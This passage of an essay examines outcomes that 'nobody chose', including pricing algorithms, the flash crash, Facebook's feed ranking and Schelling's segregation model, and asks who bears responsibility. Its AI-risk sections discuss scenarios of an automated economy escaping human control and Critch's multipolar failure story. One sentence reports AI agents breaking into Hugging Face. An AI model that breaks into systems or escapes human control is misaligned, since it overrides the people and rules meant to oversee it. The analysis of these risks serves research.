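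The sharpest price movements came from the software that had probably learned least, while the simulated sellers took hundreds of thousands of rounds of learning to reach prices that hardly moved. Damping keeps a loop near whatever level it returns to, whether that level is healthy for the market or has customers paying too much.

The speed of each feedback loop determined who could respond to it. Only a rule written in advance could stop E-mini trading during the few seconds that mattered. In the rent case, three years passed between ProPublica's report and RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, because outsiders had to find out how the software worked and then build a legal case.

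How quickly each company changed course also depended on who was harmed. Zillow lost money on its own pricing errors and stopped buying homes within weeks. Facebook's ranking and Instacart's price tests mostly harmed other people, and both companies took much longer to change course.

### Four meanings of "nobody chose it"

People who say that nobody chose an outcome may be making any of four claims:

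- Nobody designed it: no participant had the outcome as a goal.
- Nobody foresaw it: no participant expected it or had good reason to.
- Nobody could have stopped it alone: each participant would have needed others to act too.
- Nobody is responsible: no participant deserves blame, owes compensation or has a duty to prevent a repeat.

Whether anyone planned or foresaw an outcome is a separate question from whether anyone could have prevented it. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a host who thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and a guest who thought it rude to leave food on it. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until somebody explained the problem. Neither had planned or foreseen this, but either could have stopped. In the layoff model, by contrast, all ten firms understand what will happen, but none can prevent it alone.

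| Outcome | Nobody designed it | Nobody foresaw it | Nobody could have stopped it alone | Nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in Zestimates affected sale prices | True | Doubtful: economists have discussed such effects since 1928 | False: Zillow could correct or hide estimates | False: Zillow has a duty to correct errors it knows about |
| The flash crash | True, on the available evidence | True of that afternoon's crash | Unclear: a price limit on the fund company's order might have prevented it | Doubtful: the company chose a crude program, though others' selling mattered too |
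| Pricing software kept prices high | True in simulations, unknown at petrol stations | True at first, but hard to claim once researchers had published the result | Often false: a seller could change its software, at a cost | Disputed: the law looks for an agreement |
| Rents rose above the competitive level, as alleged | Disputed: somebody built the limits on rent cuts | False, according to the Justice Department | False for RealPage, true for most single landlords | Disputed: the federal case against RealPage ended without a ruling |
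| Political posts became more hostile | True | False by 2019 | False for Facebook, true for a single party | False: Facebook kept most weights after the warnings |
| The AI investment boom | True of the whole boom, though each investment was deliberate | False: the companies discuss its risks openly | True of the boom, false of each company's own work | False, though many people share the responsibility |
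| An economy escapes human control | True by assumption | False: researchers have already described it | True by assumption, in the later stages | Undecided: it depends on what people do with the warnings |

The claim that nobody foresaw an outcome is the first to stop being valid. In May 2010 the fund company could say that it hadn't expected a crash, but a company that placed the same order today could not. Ignorance can also be reasonable when firms cannot see one another's software. Chiodo and Müller propose public registers of algorithms, which would leave fewer firms able to plead ignorance for that reason.

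The number of possible interactions between pairs of systems grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Five programs form 10 pairs, and ten programs form 45. Reducing the number of programs would make a market easier to understand, but it could also reduce competition, so the growth in interactions is a better argument for keeping registers of programs than for limiting their number.

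Someone can be clearly responsible for an outcome that nobody wanted or expected. In August 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, forgot to copy new code to a server. The firm's software then kept repeating orders it had already completed, and Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

### Results without a plan

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the first claim its classic form in 1767. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, he argued that people trying to remove inconveniences or gain nearby advantages arrive at results they had not imagined. He concluded that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Hayek based his idea of "spontaneous order" on this remark, according to the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*.

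Ferguson's phrase means only that nobody designed the result. It applies to a bank run as well as to a language or a market, and it leaves open whether people should change the result once they understand it.

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) showed that a result can be far from what the people producing it want. In a small version of his model, eight people from two groups, A and B, stand in a line. Each is content if at least half of their immediate neighbours belong to their own group. A person at either end has only one neighbour, so they are content only if that neighbour is from their group. Going from left to right, each discontented person moves to the nearest place where they would be content.

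| Move | The line afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B |
| The first A passes one B | B A A B A B A B |
| The first B passes two As | A A B B A B A B |
| The third A passes one B | A A B B B A A B |
| The last B passes two As | A A B B B B A A |

Everybody is now content, but half of the people have no neighbour from the other group. The order A A B B A A B B would also have satisfied everyone and left only the two people at the ends without such a neighbour. The line doesn't reach that order because each person looks for a place that suits them and ignores the effect on everyone else.

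Schelling did the same with 70 people who each considered the four nearest people on either side. At the start, 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves, everyone was content and living in one of six solid blocks. By then 81.5% of people's neighbours were from their own group, though they needed only 50% to be content.

In some versions of the model, the blocks stop growing at a certain size, as American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* explains. But the blocks may persist even if people's preferences change. Schelling found that if everyone also wanted two or three neighbours from the other group, but still refused to be in a local minority, they would keep moving around inside their own block and the blocks would remain.

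He concluded that one usually cannot infer individuals' motives from the overall pattern. A segregated line does not prove that people wanted segregation, just as a high price does not prove that sellers wanted to collude. But a pattern that could have arisen without a plan may still have been planned.

Governments, lenders and property owners deliberately kept Black people out of many neighbourhoods in American cities, but someone who knew only Schelling's model could mistake the resulting segregation for an outcome nobody chose. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and separation by income, and accepted that both might matter more than the process he studied. In *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America began.

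### Responsibility shared among many people

Even when people caused an outcome, it can be hard to say which of them should be held responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Suppose an engineer writes a limit on rent cuts, a manager approves it, a landlord licenses the software and a leasing agent accepts its recommendation. Each made a small contribution and can blame the others.

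Thompson preferred to ask whether each person had contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole organisation, which lets each person in it escape blame. The leasing agent might have known little and feared losing her job. The manager who approved the limit would have a much weaker excuse. An investigation takes longer when many people contributed, but that doesn't reduce what any one of them knew.

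Thompson's questions work less well when nobody has broken a rule. Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, described such a case in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her apartment because a developer is converting the building. Housing near her job is too expensive, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds an apartment she can afford but can't pay the deposit of three months' rent, and she risks becoming homeless. The people she deals with follow ordinary rules, and some are kind to her.

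Young called this structural injustice: many people's mostly acceptable behaviour combines to put some people in danger while giving others more opportunities. She thought it a mistake to look only for a guilty person. In her view, everyone whose actions help sustain the structure, including its victims, has a duty to work with others to change it. The duty is greater for those who have more power over the structure, benefit from it, or can easily organise. Victims have the strongest interest in change.

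In the foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that if people have a duty to change something this year and do nothing, they deserve blame next year. Her objection fits Facebook well. Its staff may have been blameless in January 2018, when they expected the new ranking to be good for users, but by 2019 they had been warned about it and had the power to change it.

RealPage may not be a case of structural injustice. If the Justice Department's allegations are right, the company and its customers broke the law, so Thompson's questions fit the case better. But tenants like Sandy could still face high rents even if every landlord obeys the settlement.

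*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structure as a third explanation of harm from AI, alongside the usual two (accident and misuse). Structural analysis examines how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For instance, the technology might create a new conflict between private gain and public safety, or make competitors believe that the winner will take everything. The paper gives nuclear deterrence as an area where harm may fit neither of the usual explanations.

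Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this with a story about two countries that build systems to detect attacks and threaten total retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. The malfunction is an accident, but it is fatal only because the countries had arranged to answer any apparent attack with annihilation. Better sensors and a less dangerous arrangement would both help.

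All three explanations apply to the flash crash. Sarao's false orders were misuse, whatever their effect. The fund company says it didn't intend the consequences of its sale. The third explanation, the market's structure, applies because many trading firms had separately decided to stop buying in an emergency.

### Does talk of emergence protect those who profit?

People often call an outcome emergent when it arises from many interactions without anyone planning it. A company that profits from the outcome can use the word to avoid mentioning its own part in it, just as a landlord who says the market raised the rent omits his own decision to raise it.

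In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala calls it "automated deniability" when responsibility is spread across opaque systems until nobody is clearly accountable. He contrasts fast financial markets with the programs that match kidney donors to patients, which operate under rules on fairness and accountability. Both are complicated, so complexity alone cannot excuse having nobody responsible. He recommends that African countries require a stress test before any large automated market opens and name a regulator with the power to withdraw the market.

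This criticism is right about several of the cases. Facebook's weights, RealPage's limits on rent cuts and Instacart's random prices were all decisions, and the people who made them could have chosen differently. The results can be called emergent because they spread through other people's reactions, but they still began with those decisions.

Profit is weak evidence of who caused an outcome. In Lee's experiment with four language models, Gemini raised prices, but DeepSeek made the most money. Investors who owned shares in a landlord may have gained from higher rents without knowing that RealPage existed. Profit can still create a duty, because a company that keeps money from a practice after learning that it harms people can hardly claim to be uninvolved.

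The dates of warnings are better evidence of whether a company chose an outcome than profits or general statements about complexity. An investigator can ask when the company learned of the harm, what it could have changed then and what it did next. Internal reports helped answer these questions about Facebook. No comparable records are public for the German petrol stations, so blaming their owners for tacit collusion would be premature.

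### Does blaming individuals leave the incentives in place?

The opposite objection is that naming culprits achieves little if their successors face the same pressures. If one of the ten firms in the layoff model hired a more generous chief executive, it would either automate anyway or lose 25. *Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's 2017 book *WTF?*, includes a real example that the writer Douglas Rushkoff told him. The head of a very large American company cried as she described how investors had punished her for trying to consider social value, forcing her to reverse course.

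Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop his concept, argued similarly in a comment posted as tkgilbert. He said that roles in some markets explain more than the particular firms that fill them, so an investigator should ask whether there are monopolies, unions or regulators that companies can capture.

Schelling's line suggests that a simple restriction can sometimes replace an agreement. When one group was small, its members had to travel a long way to find a place where half their neighbours were like them. Schelling then limited how far people could move. Those who couldn't reach a satisfactory place settled for one where three of their eight neighbours were like them. Others joined them there. Everyone ended up with at least half their neighbours like them, after shorter journeys than before, without having to be generous or anticipate what others would do.

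He also noted that people who would not donate money to the government may still vote for taxes. Similarly, a company's refusal to slow down when its competitors don't is weak evidence about whether it would support a law that slowed everyone down.

Still, blame can change incentives if the firm has to pay damages. Suppose an illegal practice had the same payoffs as the layoff example, so that a firm gains 25 and costs the others 45. Full compensation would deter it, as the proposed tax on automation would. But if courts caught only half of such firms, the expected payment would be 22.5, and the practice would still be profitable. Successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. At that rate, courts would need to catch only about one firm in five to deter the practice.

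Critch recommends working on both the participants and the pressure they face, and the mix should depend on the case. Fining one company makes sense when that company controls the weights or the data, but much less sense in the layoff model, where any of the ten firms could have been first.

### Does the combined system choose?

If no person chose an outcome, perhaps the combination of people, software and prices did. O'Reilly comes close to saying this when he argues that financial markets already resemble a rogue AI made of people and machines. He says the markets' "fitness function", the measure that determines what survives, is the share price. Companies can raise their earnings per share without producing anything new by buying back their own shares, and he cites research that Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion, or 51% of their profits, on buybacks from 2004 to 2013.

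The history O'Reilly recounts makes the comparison less convincing. Western governments aimed at full employment after the Second World War and at low inflation from the 1970s. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's duty was to its shareholders, and General Electric's chief executive, Jack Welch, put a version of this into practice from 1981. Identifiable people made these arguments and policies, and O'Reilly concludes that "we chose it ourselves".

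He also names organisations that have prospered with other aims, such as Vanguard, an investment company owned by its funds, and REI, a shop owned by its customers. If markets forced every company to serve outside shareholders, these should have failed. Markets do put pressure on companies, but they leave more freedom than a rogue AI would.

Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that all three reduce a complicated world to narrow inputs (bits for machines, entries on forms for bureaucracies, and prices for markets) and then look for patterns in them. They can produce useful results that people struggle to explain. Danzig calls them intelligent for this reason, without claiming that they want anything.

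Engineers usually test a machine and then approve it. Danzig thinks software that continues to learn should instead be treated like a junior official, whom an organisation keeps supervising, auditing and reassessing after hiring. He also expects the most urgent problems to come from how markets and bureaucracies use machines. The rent case fits that expectation, because RealPage's program would have mattered little if only a few landlords had used it.

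Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, agree that machine learning, prices and institutions are alike but resist calling any of them an agent. They argue that a large model summarises and reorganises what people have written, much as a price summarises what buyers and sellers know. Such summaries leave things out. Prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions, and the few figures that central banks watched before 2008 did not show the growing instability in housing.

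Farrell and colleagues suggest that people mistake markets and states for agents because stories about characters are easier to follow than accounts of large systems. They reserve the word "agent" for beings that can perceive a changing world, revise their understanding of it and form new goals. Their view of language models fits a chatbot better than the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which carried out a long series of actions. But even if a program acts for itself, that doesn't make the market around it an agent.

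Critch's robust processes continue when somebody interferes with one participant, and he offers an informal definition that would count them as agents. But he advises readers not to use it because it would cause more confusion than it is worth. By that definition, a group of friends walking to a restaurant, one of his examples, would itself be an agent, although the friends' own wishes already explain where they go.

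These writers disagree less than their wording suggests. Even O'Reilly says the market is "not yet intelligent or autonomous". They still disagree about whether a market steers towards a target, which it could do without being conscious or having a plan.

### How to tell an optimiser from a pattern

An optimiser can be defined as a process that tends to find outcomes that score well on some measure. This definition is too broad, because almost any regular process maximises something if an observer picks the measure afterwards. In the forum discussion *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one participant said that water flowing downhill was an optimisation process.

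Another participant replied that water lacks "retargetability". If somebody changes which animals survive, natural selection produces different animals by the same mechanism, and if somebody changes what a person wants, the person makes different plans, but water keeps going downhill. The first participant answered that one could shape the ground so that water solved a chosen problem, and that retargetability was not a standard requirement. The objection is fair, but the idea is still useful because researchers can test it.

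Schelling's blocks do badly on this test, because giving everyone a taste for a few neighbours from the other group changes each person's goal but leaves the pattern the same. Facebook's feed does much better, since some political parties said they changed what they posted after the company changed the ranking weights. The feed and its publishers were together steering towards a target that Facebook had set.

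Markets partly pass this test. A carbon tax, for example, gives companies that already look for cheaper fuel a reason to look for cleaner fuel too. But it is hard to say what a market maximises before anyone adjusts it. Economists can prove that, under idealised conditions, trade reaches a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Many outcomes fit that description, including some in which one person owns nearly everything. Which one a market reaches depends on who owned what at the start.

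*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to doubt that markets are powerful optimisers. It calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because the market compares offers that people inside firms have to invent. Bankruptcy weeds out bad firms, but it reveals little about which decisions were bad, since a single failure may follow millions of them. Successful firms also cannot copy themselves exactly, so good management spreads slowly.

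Software could change that, because firms can copy it exactly. If programs made most business decisions, competition could select among copies and small variations of them, as natural selection does. Markets would then optimise more strongly than they do now, which would make the scenarios of an automated economy more plausible. The choice of rules would also matter more, because firms would adapt faster to a badly chosen target.

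Researchers can look for steering by blocking a process's usual route and seeing whether it reaches the same result another way. The RealPage settlement allows such a test because it bars the software from using competitors' current private data. If rents at competing buildings then stop moving together, the pattern depended on those data. If rents stay aligned and above the competitive level, the software or the landlords may have found another route, such as reacting to advertised rents. Researchers would first have to rule out shared causes, such as rising insurance costs or a shortage of apartments.

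Showing that a market is an agent would require a harder test. An agent can prepare for an obstacle before meeting it, as companies do when they lobby against a proposed law. But the companies' own aims fully explain that lobbying. Evidence that the market is a separate agent would have to include preparation that no participant's aims could explain, and none of the cases contains any.
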